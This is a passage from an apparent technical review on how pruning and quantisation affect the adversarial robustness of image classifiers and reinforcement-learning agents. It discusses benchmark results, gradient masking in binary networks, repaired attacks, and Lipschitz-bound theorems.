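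To compare the methods properly, Piras and colleagues used the available code to prune two architectures, ResNet-18 and VGG-16, on CIFAR-10 and SVHN at three levels of sparsity. They had ten methods for removing individual weights and four for removing filters, which makes 168 models in all. They ran AutoAttack on the whole test set with a budget of 8/255. Fourteen of the 168 entries are blank, all of them on SVHN, where the researchers had trouble getting some methods to train. The CIFAR-10 results are therefore more reliable. They include the dense networks that five of the methods started from, so it is possible to see what each one lost. These are the robust accuracies for ResNet-18 after removing individual weights:

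| Method | Dense | 90% sparse | 95% sparse | 99% sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADMM | 44.4% | 43.7% | 42.6% | 37.2% |
| HYDRA | 46.9% | 43.3% | 42.5% | 38.8% |
| HARP | 49.5% | 45.4% | 45.7% | 45.5% |
| PwoA | 49.5% | 45.4% | 41.3% | 29.0% |
| MAD | 43.5% | 41.1% | 39.0% | 29.3% |

HARP lost about 4 points of accuracy under attack at every sparsity level, including 99%. Its ordinary accuracy rose from 81.3% to about 83%, so a developer who checked only ordinary accuracy would have concluded that pruning had improved the network. RADMM lost less than 1 point of accuracy under attack at 90% sparsity, but it started from a weaker network and ended up less robust than HARP.

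PwoA began with the same dense network as HARP and lost more than 20 points at 99% sparsity. It fine-tunes the pruned network to copy the dense one, without generating new adversarial examples. This saves computation, but copying may not be enough when so few weights remain. MAD's results could be unfairly low, because Piras and colleagues' versions of it scored about 5 points below the original paper's on CIFAR-10.

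On SVHN, pruning sometimes seemed to improve robustness. The robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 pruned with HARP rose from 42.1% to 45.4% at 90% sparsity and 46.0% at 95%, then fell to 34.4% at 99%. But the pruned networks had received extra adversarial training during fine-tuning, and the benchmark has no dense network with the same extra training, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from pruning.

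Removing filters usually lowered robust accuracy more than removing individual weights. At 90% sparsity on CIFAR-10, HARP's ResNet-18 had 41.6% robust accuracy with filters removed, about 4 points less than with individual weights removed. One method, TwinRep, did slightly better with filters removed.

Only HARP and FlyingBird, which removes and restores weights during training, stayed above 40% robust accuracy at 99% sparsity on both CIFAR-10 architectures. Both adjust how much they remove from each layer, and Piras and colleagues suspected that this explained their lead. They tested the idea with LAMP, a cheap rule that compares each weight with the others in its layer:

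score of w = w² / (sum of the squares of w and of the larger weights in its layer)

LAMP then removes the weights with the lowest scores across the whole network. Suppose one layer has weights (0.9, 0.1, 0.1), another has (0.3, 0.3, 0.3), and we need to remove two of the six. Removing an equal share from each layer would delete one 0.1 and one 0.3. Under LAMP, each 0.1 scores about 0.01 and the lowest score in the second layer is 0.33, so LAMP removes both 0.1s and leaves the second layer intact.

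Spreading the sparsity better across layers was enough to raise the robust accuracy of simple magnitude pruning from 30.0% to 37.0% on ResNet-18 at 99% sparsity. That beat five of the ten specialised methods, including PwoA and MAD, though Piras and colleagues could not reproduce the original results of two of those five. At 90% sparsity the gain was smaller, from 39.7% to 42.2%. Much of the benefit of a complicated method may therefore come from how it spreads the sparsity across layers. Most papers had never compared their method with a simple rule, so their results could not have shown this.

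### Inflated scores and changing rankings

Piras and colleagues also compared their AutoAttack results with the PGD results in the original papers, which were 1.7 to 6.4 points higher. TwinRep had the largest difference, with 49.3% in its paper and 42.9% in the benchmark at 90% sparsity. The comparison is a little rough because the networks were retrained and the sparsities did not always match. For RADMM, the mismatch strengthens the evidence that the PGD figures were too high, since the paper reported 47.0% with 93.75% of the weights removed, and the benchmark found 43.7% with only 90% removed.

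AutoAttack tends to lower the scores of dense networks too, so these differences do not show that pruning makes PGD overestimate robustness. But they are as large as the effect the tests are meant to measure. FlyingBird's published PGD score at 90% sparsity, 51.0%, is higher than the 49.5% that HARP's dense network scored under AutoAttack, but FlyingBird scored 46.5% under AutoAttack.

Testing at a single budget can also mislead. Piras and colleagues ran a version of the Fast Minimum-Norm attack, which looks for the smallest change to each image that fools the network, so one run gives robust accuracy across a range of budgets. For example, if the smallest changes for four images are 2, 5, 9 and 12 brightness levels, robust accuracy is 75% at a budget of 4, 50% at 8 and 25% at 10.

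Among HARP, FlyingBird and HYDRA on CIFAR-10, HARP was the most robust at small perturbation budgets and HYDRA at large ones. FlyingBird usually led only in a narrow range around 8/255, the budget that most papers report. A developer therefore could not rely on a ranking at 8/255 to choose a network for use against a weaker or stronger attacker.

### Preserving robustness or creating it again

Since most of these methods end with adversarial fine-tuning, the final score does not show how much robustness remained after pruning. For comparison, Thorsteinsson and colleagues pruned an ordinary ResNet-18 and an adversarially trained one to 80% structured sparsity, then measured accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 with different kinds of fine-tuning.

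| Network before pruning | No fine-tuning | Ordinary fine-tuning | Adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% | 57.0% |
| Adversarially trained | 35.3% | 3.3% | 57.1% |

Some robustness survived pruning in the adversarially trained network, but ordinary fine-tuning then destroyed most of it. This is an easy mistake to make, because the same fine-tuning raised accuracy on unattacked inputs from 75.0% to 89.3%. After adversarial fine-tuning, the choice of starting network made almost no difference. At least in this experiment, adversarial fine-tuning could create robustness from scratch, so pruning did not need to preserve any.

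Thorsteinsson and colleagues fine-tuned for only three epochs (passes through the training data) in their main experiments. They estimate that fine-tuning a compressed CIFAR-10 model takes about 10 minutes, compared with 118 minutes for full adversarial training of a dense one.

Their broader claim, that this makes compressed models about as robust as adversarially trained dense ones, is harder to assess. In the larger experiments they used two of AutoAttack's four attacks, both gradient-based, and their dense networks were weak baselines. An adversarially trained Wide ResNet reached only 20.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, less than half of what HARP's dense ResNet-18 reached under the full AutoAttack. On Tiny ImageNet, the adversarially trained dense network scored 0.4%, while a pruned network with no adversarial training scored 5.7%. They acknowledge that the adversarial training there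 was "sub-optimal".

The choice of weights can still matter, especially when very few remain. Piras, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *S2AP*, point out that HYDRA and HARP can be unstable, because a slight change in the scores near the cut-off changes which weights stay. Their addition, S2AP, looks for scores that still work after a small, deliberately harmful change z:

minimise over s [ maximum over permitted z of the adversarial loss of θ ⊙ M(s + z, k) ]

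On a VGG-16 for CIFAR-10 at 99% sparsity, S2AP raised HARP's robust accuracy before fine-tuning from 24.2% to 36.4%. Fine-tuning removed nearly all of the difference, with HARP scoring 41.4% without S2AP and 42.0% with it. S2AP typically improved the final networks by about 1 point and added roughly 15% to the computing time for pruning. On SVHN, however, it sometimes made the result several points worse.

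In the same experiments, HARP kept more of its robustness at 90% sparsity than it did in the earlier benchmark. Without S2AP, its ResNet-18 had 49.4% robust accuracy when dense and 49.5% at 90% sparsity. At 99% sparsity it fell to 42.2%, which is worse than in the benchmark. The method, architecture, dataset and attack were the same, so training details probably account for much of the difference. The loss measured at 90% sparsity, whether zero or four points, may therefore not hold for a network that someone else has trained.

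The losses were much larger on ImageNet. A dense ResNet-50 had 36.8% robust accuracy, while copies pruned with HARP had 33.0% at 80% sparsity, 24.1% at 90% and 12.9% at 99%. S2AP raised these by 1.6 to 2.8 points. At 80% sparsity, HARP's ordinary accuracy was slightly higher than the dense network's, 61.5% against 60.3%, so the loss of robustness again could not be detected from ordinary accuracy. ImageNet is a harder task, so fewer weights may be removable without harm. The researchers also fine-tuned for only 25 epochs there, compared with 100 on the smaller datasets, and longer fine-tuning might have recovered more robustness.

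They also pruned a small vision transformer, an image model with the same basic design as most language models, and believe they were the first to try adversarial pruning on one. When pruned with HYDRA, its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 26.5% at 20% sparsity and 25.3% at 40%. They list no score for the dense transformer, so it is unknown how much robust accuracy it lost in the first 20% of pruning.

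## Why do quantised networks look more robust than they are?

Quantised networks often look robust because gradient masking makes attacks on them fail. The clearest cases are binary networks, in which every weight is −1 or +1. Some of these kept up to 78% accuracy under PGD, but Gupta and Ajanthan (2022) found in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks* that a small correction to the attack reduced their accuracy to almost zero. There is less evidence on 4-bit and 8-bit networks. The most carefully checked 8-bit result suggests that 8-bit networks are about as easy to attack as the dense model.

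### The early claim that binary networks resist attack

Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017) argued in *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* that very low precision improves resistance to some attacks, as well as saving memory. They trained classifiers whose hidden layers used only −1 and +1 for both weights and activations, and attacked them directly with FGSM. They also attacked each network through a stand-in, a small ordinary network that they had trained to copy its answers. These are the accuracies of their widest networks on handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.3 on pixel values between 0 and 1:

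| Network | Direct FGSM | FGSM through a stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 17% | 73% |
| Binary | 78% | 39% |
| Binary, with a small scaling factor | 16% | 54% |

The binary network did far better than the full-precision network under the direct attack, but far worse under the transferred attack. An attacker who knows the weights can also build a substitute network and transfer attacks from it, so the binary network's robust accuracy was at most 39%. The third network had an extra factor in its hidden layers that made its class scores smaller, and it had no advantage under direct FGSM.

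Galloway and colleagues themselves suspected gradient masking. They had measured class scores about four times larger in a plain binary network than in the scaled or full-precision ones, and they noticed that binary networks have discontinuous gradients. But they still saw a real benefit in results from the Carlini–Wagner attack. After 100 steps, the attack had reduced the accuracy of nearly all the full-precision networks to 0%, while a binary network kept 22%. Another binary network, which redrew the weights of one layer at random each time it ran, kept 71%, but its accuracy fell to 38% with 1,000 steps. Random weights give the attacker a different gradient at every step, which slows the attack but doesn't remove the adversarial examples.

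### How rounding misleads an attack

Suppose a network has one input, x, which starts at 0 and which the attacker may move by up to 0.1 in either direction. The network computes:

output = 3 · round(0.1 + x) + round(0.45 − x)

The output starts at 0 and the attacker wants to raise it. The true gradient is zero, because a tiny change in x changes neither rounded value. The straight-through estimate ignores the rounding and gives a slope of 3 − 1 = 2, so the attack increases x to 0.1. Both terms still round to 0, and the attack fails. Moving x to −0.1 would have turned the second term into round(0.55) = 1 and raised the output to 1. An adversarial example therefore existed within the budget, but the estimated gradient pointed away from it.

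In a binary network, each neuron adds up its inputs and outputs only the sign of the total. The usual straight-through estimate treats the sign function as a sloping line between −1 and 1 and as flat elsewhere, so a neuron with a total of 5 passes back no gradient. *Combinatorial Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks* (Khalil, Gupta and Dilkina, 2018) compared a small binary network with the smooth approximation that gradient attacks use. Varying a single input changed the two class scores very differently in the two versions.

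### How confidence hides the gradient

Gradients can also fail when a network is too confident. A classifier gives each class a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. With two classes, if the true class leads by a gap g, the usual loss is log(1 + e^(−g)). Its gradient is:

∇ₓL = −∇ₓg / (1 + e^g)

The factor 1 / (1 + e^g) is the probability the network gives to the wrong class. If the gap g is 40, this factor is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, so the gradient is practically zero even if a small change to the image would greatly reduce the gap.

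FGSM and PGD use only the sign of the gradient, so its size would not matter if arithmetic were exact. But in 32-bit arithmetic, when the true class's logit is far enough above the others, its probability rounds to exactly 1, which leaves no error to pass back from that class. Once the gap exceeds about 100, the wrong classes' probabilities also become exactly 0. The whole gradient is then zero, and so is its sign, so the attack does not change the image.

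Multiplying both scores by 0.1 reduces the gap from 40 to 4. The wrong class then has probability 0.018, and the gradient is 0.1 × 0.018 = 0.0018 times ∇ₓg, which is large enough to use.

### Repairing the attack

Gupta and Ajanthan tested two kinds of binary network on CIFAR-10, one with only binary weights and one with both binary weights and binary activations. They attacked both directly with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. The last column shows the results for PGD++, their repaired version of the attack.

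| Network | No attack | PGD | PGD, best of 20 random starts | Repaired PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, full precision | 94.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18, binary weights | 93.2% | 27.0% | 17.9% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18, binary weights and activations | 87.7% | 8.6% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| VGG-16, full precision | 93.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| VGG-16, binary weights | 91.5% | 47.3% | 38.5% | 0.0% |
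| VGG-16, binary weights and activations | 89.7% | 78.0% | 59.3% | 0.0% |

Before repairing the attack, the researchers checked the binary networks for gradient masking and found signs of it. Giving PGD more steps did not strengthen the attack, and no step size reduced the networks' accuracy to zero. Adversarial examples computed on the full-precision counterpart also did more damage than those computed on the binary network itself. Enlarging the perturbation budget showed nothing wrong, so that check alone would have missed the problem. The researchers attributed this result to PGD's random starting point, which moves the image a little even when the gradient is zero.

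The repair, called temperature scaling, multiplies all the class scores z by one positive number β before the softmax:

p(β) = softmax(βz)

If one score is larger than another, it is still larger after both are multiplied by β, so no prediction changes. By the chain rule, the gradient becomes:

∇ₓL = β · (p(β) − y) · J

Here y is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, and J is a table of how much each class score changes when each pixel changes. If β is too large, p(β) is almost equal to y, so the middle term is close to zero. If β is close to zero, the whole product is too.

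A very small β also makes the probabilities nearly equal, so the attack pushes the image towards all the wrong classes at once and may not push it enough towards the closest one. This probably explains why a fixed β of 0.1 weakened the attack on networks that were not overconfident. On one adversarially trained binary network, this setting raised accuracy under PGD from 41.3% to 54.2%.

Gupta and Ajanthan therefore chose β in two ways. The first starts from the average factor by which J enlarges changes to the image. That factor was about 35 for the ResNet-18 with binary weights, compared with 8 for the full-precision one, so they set β to about 1/35 for the binary network. They then lowered β if the true class's probability was still within 0.01 of 1. This method increased the time FGSM took per image only from 0.015 to 0.016 seconds. In the second method, they tried a range of values for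 each image and picked the one at which the gradient responded most strongly to changes in the image.

The results also help to separate the two causes of masking. The networks with only binary weights did not round their activations, so the gradient with respect to the image was exact. PGD still failed on many images, so overconfidence must have been responsible. Measurements on 500 images support this, since the average length of the signed gradient before the repair was only 79% of its length afterwards. If the gradient vanishes for a whole image at a time, about a fifth of the images had no gradient before the repair.

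Bernhard and colleagues attributed severe gradient masking mainly to the rounding of activations. In the VGG-16 with binary activations, however, scaling down the scores was enough to lower accuracy under attack from 78.0% to 0.01%. The straight-through gradient estimate may have been inaccurate, but it was good enough for the attack once the scores were smaller.

Some binary networks don't have this fault. Those designed for ImageNet usually keep their first and last layers at full precision and include scaling factors in each layer. Gupta and Ajanthan attacked such networks with unmodified FGSM and PGD, and both succeeded every time. This agrees with what Galloway and colleagues saw when they added a scaling factor to their own networks.

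### Attacks that don't use gradients

An attacker could also avoid gradients altogether. Khalil and colleagues wrote the attack on a binary network as an integer program, which is an optimisation problem where some of the unknowns must be whole numbers. The unknowns are the change to each pixel, p, and whether each neuron is on or off. The solver looks for:

the largest value of f_target(x + p) − f_predicted(x + p), with every pixel change between −ε and ε

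Here f is the score of a class. Further constraints make every neuron's state agree with the layer before it, so the solver works on the real network, including its rounding. In the example with one input, it would find the move to −0.1 that a gradient-based attack missed. If the solver finishes, it returns the best possible attack.

But the solver often doesn't finish. With a budget of 0.01, it took 27 seconds on average for a network with two layers of 100 neurons, and 777 seconds for one with two layers of 200. With larger budgets, most runs reached the half-hour limit.

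Khalil and colleagues' faster method, IProp, breaks the problem into one small integer program per layer. It works out which neurons in the last hidden layer would have to switch to favour the wrong class, and tries to switch only a few of them at a time. It then finds a pattern in the previous layer that would produce those switches, and continues backwards until it reaches the pixels. IProp beat a repeated version of FGSM on nearly all their networks and budgets, which showed that the gradient attack had missed many adversarial examples. Gupta and Ajanthan later compared IProp with their repaired PGD on a small network of the same kind, and PGD fooled it more often.

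Rounding can also make attacks that only query the network fail. ZOO, for example, estimates the gradient by changing a pixel slightly up and down and comparing the outputs. If both changes round to the same value, it estimates a slope of zero. Square Attack makes larger changes, but it only reduced the accuracy of the ResNet-18 with binary weights and activations to 21.5%, while repaired PGD reduced it to almost zero. The failure of a query attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness, but it is a good sign of gradient masking if a query attack succeeds where PGD fails.

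This matters for a later claim that binary networks are "resilient". *BreakingBED* (Vemparala, Frickenstein and colleagues, 2021) ran PGD with a small budget on compressed versions of two image classifiers. The ordinary and pruned versions of the smaller one fell to chance within 5 steps. Its binary versions took between 20 and about 60 steps, so they were slower to attack but still failed. One binary version of the larger classifier never fell that far. Binary networks also held out better against two query attacks. But the Carlini–Wagner attack, which avoids the softmax by working from the raw scores, quickly broke every network. Vemparala and colleagues say that the straight-through estimate makes binary networks harder to attack.

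### Error amplification

In *Defensive Quantization*, Lin, Gan and Han (2019) found the opposite, that quantised networks were easier to fool. They rounded the activations of a large CIFAR-10 classifier and attacked each version directly with FGSM at 8/255.

| Bits per activation | No attack | FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 94.8% | 39.3% |
| 5 | 94.7% | 30.2% |
| 4 | 93.9% | 19.0% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 14.1% |
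| 2 | 84.9% | 8.5% |

At 5 bits, the network had lost almost no accuracy on clean inputs but 9 points under attack. Lin and colleagues attribute this to error amplification. The network's activations lie between 0 and 6. With three bits, for example, they can take eight values in that range, about 0.86 apart. If an attack moves an activation from 0.1 to 0.3, both values round to 0 and the change disappears. If it moves one from 0.3 to 0.5, the rounded value goes from 0 to 0.86, which is more than four times the original change.

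They measured the overall effect in the network's first layer, using 128 images. Rounding to 3 bits reduced the difference between clean and attacked activations when the budget was small, and increased it above about 3/255. Later layers then amplify the difference. This could make a quantised network harder to attack than the dense one at small budgets and easier at large ones. Guesmi and colleagues saw the same pattern in 2025. Under FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack, their 2-bit and 4-bit networks were more accurate than the 32-bit one at small budgets, but their accuracy fell more steeply as the budget grew.

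The accuracy losses that Lin and colleagues report are less convincing than their explanation. FGSM is a weak attack, and the dense network's 39.3% accuracy under it overstated the network's robustness, since PGD at the same budget reduced accuracy to 1%. Neither the dense network nor the quantised ones had much robustness to compare.

Their proposed defence keeps each layer from enlarging differences. A layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can increase the distance between two inputs, and the constants of successive layers multiply. Ten layers with a constant of 1.5 could enlarge a change by a factor of 58. Lin and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss to keep the constants near 1:

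(λ/2) · sum over layers of ‖WᵀW − I‖²

W is the layer's weight matrix, I is the identity matrix, and λ sets the strength of the penalty, which is smallest when the layer preserves distances. With this penalty, a 5-bit network had 51.8% accuracy under FGSM, compared with 49.1% for a full-precision network trained the same way. But PGD still reduced a 1-bit version to 4%. Lin and colleagues say that the defence also consistently helps against transferred attacks, but in their CIFAR-10 results, accuracy under transferred PGD was 64% for the ordinary full-precision network and 50% for the defended one. The defence was more useful combined with adversarial training, raising accuracy under direct PGD from 43% to 50%.

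### Which results survive better attacks

Adversarially trained networks keep real robustness after quantisation, though somewhat less than at full precision. Gupta and Ajanthan adversarially trained a ResNet-18 using three methods for making its weights binary. Under the repaired attack, the binary versions kept 39% to 42% accuracy, against 47% for the full-precision network. Repairing the attack lowered these scores by only a point or two, so masking was a minor problem here.

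But it can still occur in adversarially trained networks. Lin and colleagues reproduced an earlier defence by Rakin and colleagues that passes activations through the tanh function before rounding them to 2 bits. They compared it with a full-precision network and a more conventional 2-bit network, which clips activations to between 0 and 6. All three had adversarial training, and the transferred examples came from a separate network.

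| Network | Direct PGD | Transferred PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 50.5% | 65.6% |
| 2-bit, tanh | 71.0% | 61.6% |
| 2-bit, clipped | 48.9% | 59.4% |

The tanh network seemed 20 points more robust than the full-precision one, but transferred examples did more damage to it than direct ones, which suggests gradient masking. The conventional 2-bit network showed no such sign and lost less than 2 points under direct PGD.

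For networks without adversarial training, *On Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks Against Direct Attacks* (2024) covers the widest range of precisions, from 16 bits down to 1. It concludes that quantisation gives some protection against direct attacks. These are the results for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, with the average straight-line size of the changes that the Carlini–Wagner attack made:

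| Bits | Accuracy under FGSM | Carlini–Wagner change |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 11.9% | 0.111 |
| 16 | 36.7% | 0.112 |
| 8 | 29.9% | 0.155 |
| 4 | 29.2% | 0.249 |
| 2 | 20.6% | 0.360 |
| 1 | 13.7% | 0.822 |

The two attacks rank the quantised networks in almost opposite orders. FGSM makes the 16-bit network look the most robust, although 16 bits allow 65,536 levels, so rounding can hardly matter. Each quantised network was trained from scratch with a method that also clips activations, so clipping or training differences may explain that score better than rounding.

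The Carlini–Wagner results are more interesting because the attack succeeded on practically every image and needed larger changes at low precision. At 4 bits, the average change was more than twice that for the dense network. But the researchers set the attack to continue until the wrong class led by 5 points, and a network with smaller class scores needs a larger change to reach the same lead. The attack also depended on straight-through gradients, so it may have missed smaller adversarial changes. Even if the difference is real, all the averages except the 1-bit one are below 0.47, the L2 budget that Gupta and Ajanthan used on the same dataset.

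The study's other main evidence comes from the Boundary Attack, which starts from a random image that the network already gets wrong and moves it gradually towards the original. In the main tests it ran for only 12 to 15 steps. On the dense CIFAR-10 network it stopped 21 times further from the original than the Carlini–Wagner attack did, so these distances are a poor guide to where the decision boundary is. On handwritten digits, smaller changes were enough to fool the networks with 2 to 16 bits than the full-precision one. The 1-bit network is better evidence for the researchers' claim, since its adversarial images remained badly distorted even after 1,000 steps. The researchers did not try PGD or temperature scaling. Gupta and Ajanthan expected their repair to work on networks with more than one bit, but they tested it only on binary ones.

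At 8 bits, some of the apparent robustness again comes from weak tests. Costa and Pinto found an 8-bit network more robust than its full-precision version against some attacks, but Huckelberry and colleagues criticise them for only reusing attacks designed for ordinary networks. Rehman and Shafique checked their attacks more thoroughly, and their 8-bit brain-signal classifiers were about as easy to attack as the dense ones. Direct PGD was slightly stronger than transferred PGD, as it should be. In a pilot test, accuracy was the same with 10, 20 and 50 steps of PGD, which suggests that the attack had converged.

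Rehman and Shafique computed their attacks on a simulation of the 8-bit network, which rounds values but runs in ordinary arithmetic. To see whether the results held on a real device, they also ran the networks on a small NVIDIA computer. Its predictions on attacked inputs matched the simulation's 97.8% of the time for EEGNet and 95.0% for ShallowConvNet. However, the device kept one of EEGNet's main layers at full precision, and the "8-bit" version took about twice as long to run as the original.

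## What do theory and formal proofs say about robustness after compression?

Theory does not settle whether compression makes a network more or less robust. Two papers from 2025 that seem to reach opposite conclusions about pruning both prove upper limits on how sensitive a network could be, and the true sensitivity can be far lower. Formal verification gives exact answers, but only about the network checked. A proof about a dense network applies to its quantised copy only if the proof's margin is large enough to allow for the rounding errors.

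### How much a layer can enlarge a change

A network's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change to its input. Combined with the correct class's lead over the other classes, it gives a distance around an image within which the network's decision is guaranteed to stay the same. Suppose the correct class leads by 3 points, and a change to the image can alter that lead by at most 10 times the size of the change. Then no change smaller than 0.3 can alter the decision.

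Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for a two-layer network, according to a proof cited in *Building Compact and Robust Deep Neural Networks with Toeplitz Matrices* (2021), so no known method is fast in every case. Researchers therefore often calculate a constant for each layer and multiply them. The product is an upper limit that can be much too high, because the calculation assumes that each layer passes on changes in the direction that the next layer enlarges most. *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes a tighter method that almost matched the true constant on handwritten-digit classifiers. Training those classifiers for robustness lowered the constant significantly.

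For a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, the constant is called the operator norm of W, and its value depends on how we measure distance. For straight-line distance, it is the largest singular value of W, written ‖W‖₂. The singular values are the factors by which W stretches changes in a set of perpendicular directions. If we instead measure distance by the largest change to any single number, the constant is ‖W‖∞. To compute it, we add up the absolute values of each neuron's incoming weights, which form one row of W, and take the largest total.

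The Frobenius norm, ‖W‖_F, measures the overall size of the weights instead. It is the square root of the sum of their squares, or equivalently of the squared singular values. A matrix with singular values (1, 1, 1, 1) and one with (2, 0, 0, 0) both have a Frobenius norm of 2, but their operator norms are 1 and 2. The first matrix preserves the size of a change in any direction, while the second doubles changes in one direction and erases them in the other three. The second is also much easier to shrink with low-rank compression, which stores only the directions that matter, in this case one.

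### Why easily compressed networks may be fragile

Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, turned this observation into a theorem. Suppose we keep only the k largest singular values of an h × h matrix. Let t be the share of their total that we lose, and let b measure how uneven the kept values are, so that the smallest of them is (1 − b) times the largest. Then:

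‖W‖₂ ≤ (1 − t)/(1 − b) · (√h / k) · ‖W‖_F

For (1, 1, 1, 1), we can keep all four values, so t and b are zero and the limit is (2/4) × 2 = 1, which equals the true norm. For (2, 0, 0, 0), we keep one value and the limit is (2/1) × 2 = 4, which is twice the true norm.

The theorem has a second part, for networks in which a few neurons dominate. Here k is the number of dominant rows, and t and b describe the row totals. Each row may itself be sparse, with r important weights and a share u of its length in the rest:

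‖W‖∞ ≤ (1 − t)/(1 − b) · (√(h·r) + h·u)/k · ‖W‖_F

The limit rises when fewer neurons dominate and falls when each row has fewer important weights. Four small matrices, all with a Frobenius norm of 2, show that the true norm can behave in the same way:

| Weights in a 4 × 4 layer | True ‖W‖∞ | Limit from the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| All sixteen weights are 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| One weight of 1 in each row, in different columns | 1 | 1 |
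| One row of four 1s, the rest zero | 4 | 8 |
| A single weight of 2, the rest zero | 2 | 4 |

Concentrating the weights in one neuron doubles the true norm, while making the rows sparse halves it. This may help explain why removing individual weights usually preserves robustness better than removing whole filters. In one of Barsbey and colleagues' experiments, a penalty that encouraged individual weights to be zero offset the harm from dominant neurons. It did not help when a few singular values dominated, which agrees with the theorem, since r does not appear in the first formula.

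These formulas apply to single matrices. To cover a whole network, Barsbey and colleagues assume fully connected layers with ReLU activations, which replace negative numbers with zero. They multiply the layers' limits together and reduce the product where the strongest directions of neighbouring layers do not line up. For a classifier with two classes and the usual logistic loss, they then show that:

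loss under attack ≤ ordinary loss + ε · L · (norm of the final layer)

Here L is the upper limit on the Lipschitz constant of the layers before the final one.

In the first experiment, they trained small digit classifiers to have a few dominant singular values while holding the Frobenius norm of the hidden layer fixed. Accuracy under attack fell as the singular values became more concentrated. In a similar pair of CIFAR-10 networks, attacks used all of the 20 strongest directions in the ordinary network but mostly a few in the concentrated one. PGD found a dominant direction within six steps, while an attack that only queried the network needed about 200.

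They also fine-tuned two image transformers with a penalty designed to make a few neurons dominate. They then attacked both models directly, using one of AutoAttack's improved versions of PGD with a perturbation budget of 2/255.

| Strength of the penalty | ViT on CIFAR-10, no attack | ViT, attacked | Swin on SVHN, no attack | Swin, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | 38.3% | 88.9% | 38.4% |
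| Moderate | 89.3% | 21.9% | 88.0% | 32.6% |
| Strong | 82.9% | 11.1% | 87.5% | 8.3% |

The Swin results are more convincing because Swin's ordinary accuracy hardly changed while its robust accuracy fell by 30 points. Weaker penalties lowered either network's robust accuracy by at most 3 points.

Adversarial training made all the networks more robust, but those with more dominant neurons were still easier to attack. These networks were also more vulnerable to universal perturbations, which use one pattern for many images. Making all the weights larger reduced ordinary robustness without creating this weakness, presumably because it did not favour any particular direction.

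Most of these comparisons involve unpruned networks. The penalty makes a network easy to prune, but the weakness is present before any weights are removed. When Barsbey and colleagues pruned two adversarially trained ResNet-18s, the one trained to be compressible never matched the unpruned ordinary network. At high sparsity, however, it kept more of its standard and robust accuracy than the ordinary network did, so a developer who needs a very small network may still do better with the compressible one.

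The theorem does not prove that any of these networks is vulnerable, since a high upper limit is compatible with a low true value. In a test on small two-class digit classifiers, the limit was about ten times higher than the measured increase in loss, though the two were closely correlated (0.947). Barsbey and colleagues also prove a lower limit for single layers:

‖W‖₂ ≥ √((1 − h·t²)/k) · ‖W‖_F

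This is exact for both of the example matrices, so concentration can force a layer's norm up. But the whole network may still be robust if later layers are insensitive to the stretched direction, or if the gap between the class scores has grown by the same factor. The experiments are therefore better evidence of vulnerability than the theorem is.

### Does pruning ever make a network less robust?

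Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, seem to contradict all this. They study reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn rewards. The attacker slightly alters what the agent observes, but not the real state of the world. Their theorem covers feed-forward networks that either choose among a fixed set of actions or add random noise of a fixed size to a continuous action. It puts a limit on how much expected reward the attacker can destroy:

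lost reward ≤ α · c · L̃ · ε

The factor α depends on the size of the rewards and how much the agent values future ones, and c depends on the type of agent. Pruning affects only L̃, which is a product over the layers. Each layer contributes the smaller of ‖W‖_F and √(‖W‖₁ · ‖W‖∞), where ‖W‖₁ is the largest column sum of the weights' absolute values. Setting a weight to zero cannot increase any of these three norms, so pruning cannot increase the limit.

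The choice of norms matters here because pruning can increase a matrix's largest singular value. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1) stretches an input change by a factor of at most 1.41. Setting the −1 to zero raises that maximum to 1.62.

The network's true sensitivity can also rise while L̃ falls. Suppose two hidden neurons both output the observation x, which is positive, and the final layer combines them with weights 1 and −0.9. The two contributions nearly cancel, so the output is 0.1x. If we delete the smallest weight, −0.9, the output becomes x, which is ten times as sensitive, while L̃ falls from 1.90 to 1.41. The paper's title is therefore too strong, since pruning can worsen the true sensitivity even though it cannot worsen the limit.

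Pedley and colleagues acknowledge that the limit can be loose. For an agent that values each future reward at 99% of the one before, α is about 19,800 times the largest possible single reward, but total reward can only range from −100 to +100 times that reward. With a budget of 0.05 and a fixed set of actions, for which c is 1/4, the limit is below the largest conceivable loss only if L̃ is less than about 0.8.

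In tests on three simulated robots, pruned agents at the best sparsity for each robot earned 1.1 to 1.6 times as much reward under attack as dense agents already trained to resist attack. For the hopper, robustness improved until about 40% of the weights were removed. The half-cheetah kept its ordinary performance up to about 70% sparsity. For the two-legged walker, robustness improved at first but collapsed beyond 50% sparsity.

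The theorem limits only the extra loss caused by an attack, so the collapse does not contradict it. An agent with no weights left would ignore its observations, so altering them would cause no extra loss, but the agent would be useless. The theorem also assumes that the remaining weights stay the same. In the experiments, the agents continued to train between rounds of pruning, and that training can make weights grow.

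The two 2025 theorems are compatible because they compare different things. Pedley and colleagues delete weights from a fixed network, which reduces its Frobenius norm. Barsbey and colleagues study the effect of concentrating a network's weights in fewer places while keeping its overall size fixed. Dropping the three zero directions from the matrix with singular values (2, 0, 0, 0) does no harm, but it does not undo the concentration.

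### Moderate and excessive sparsity

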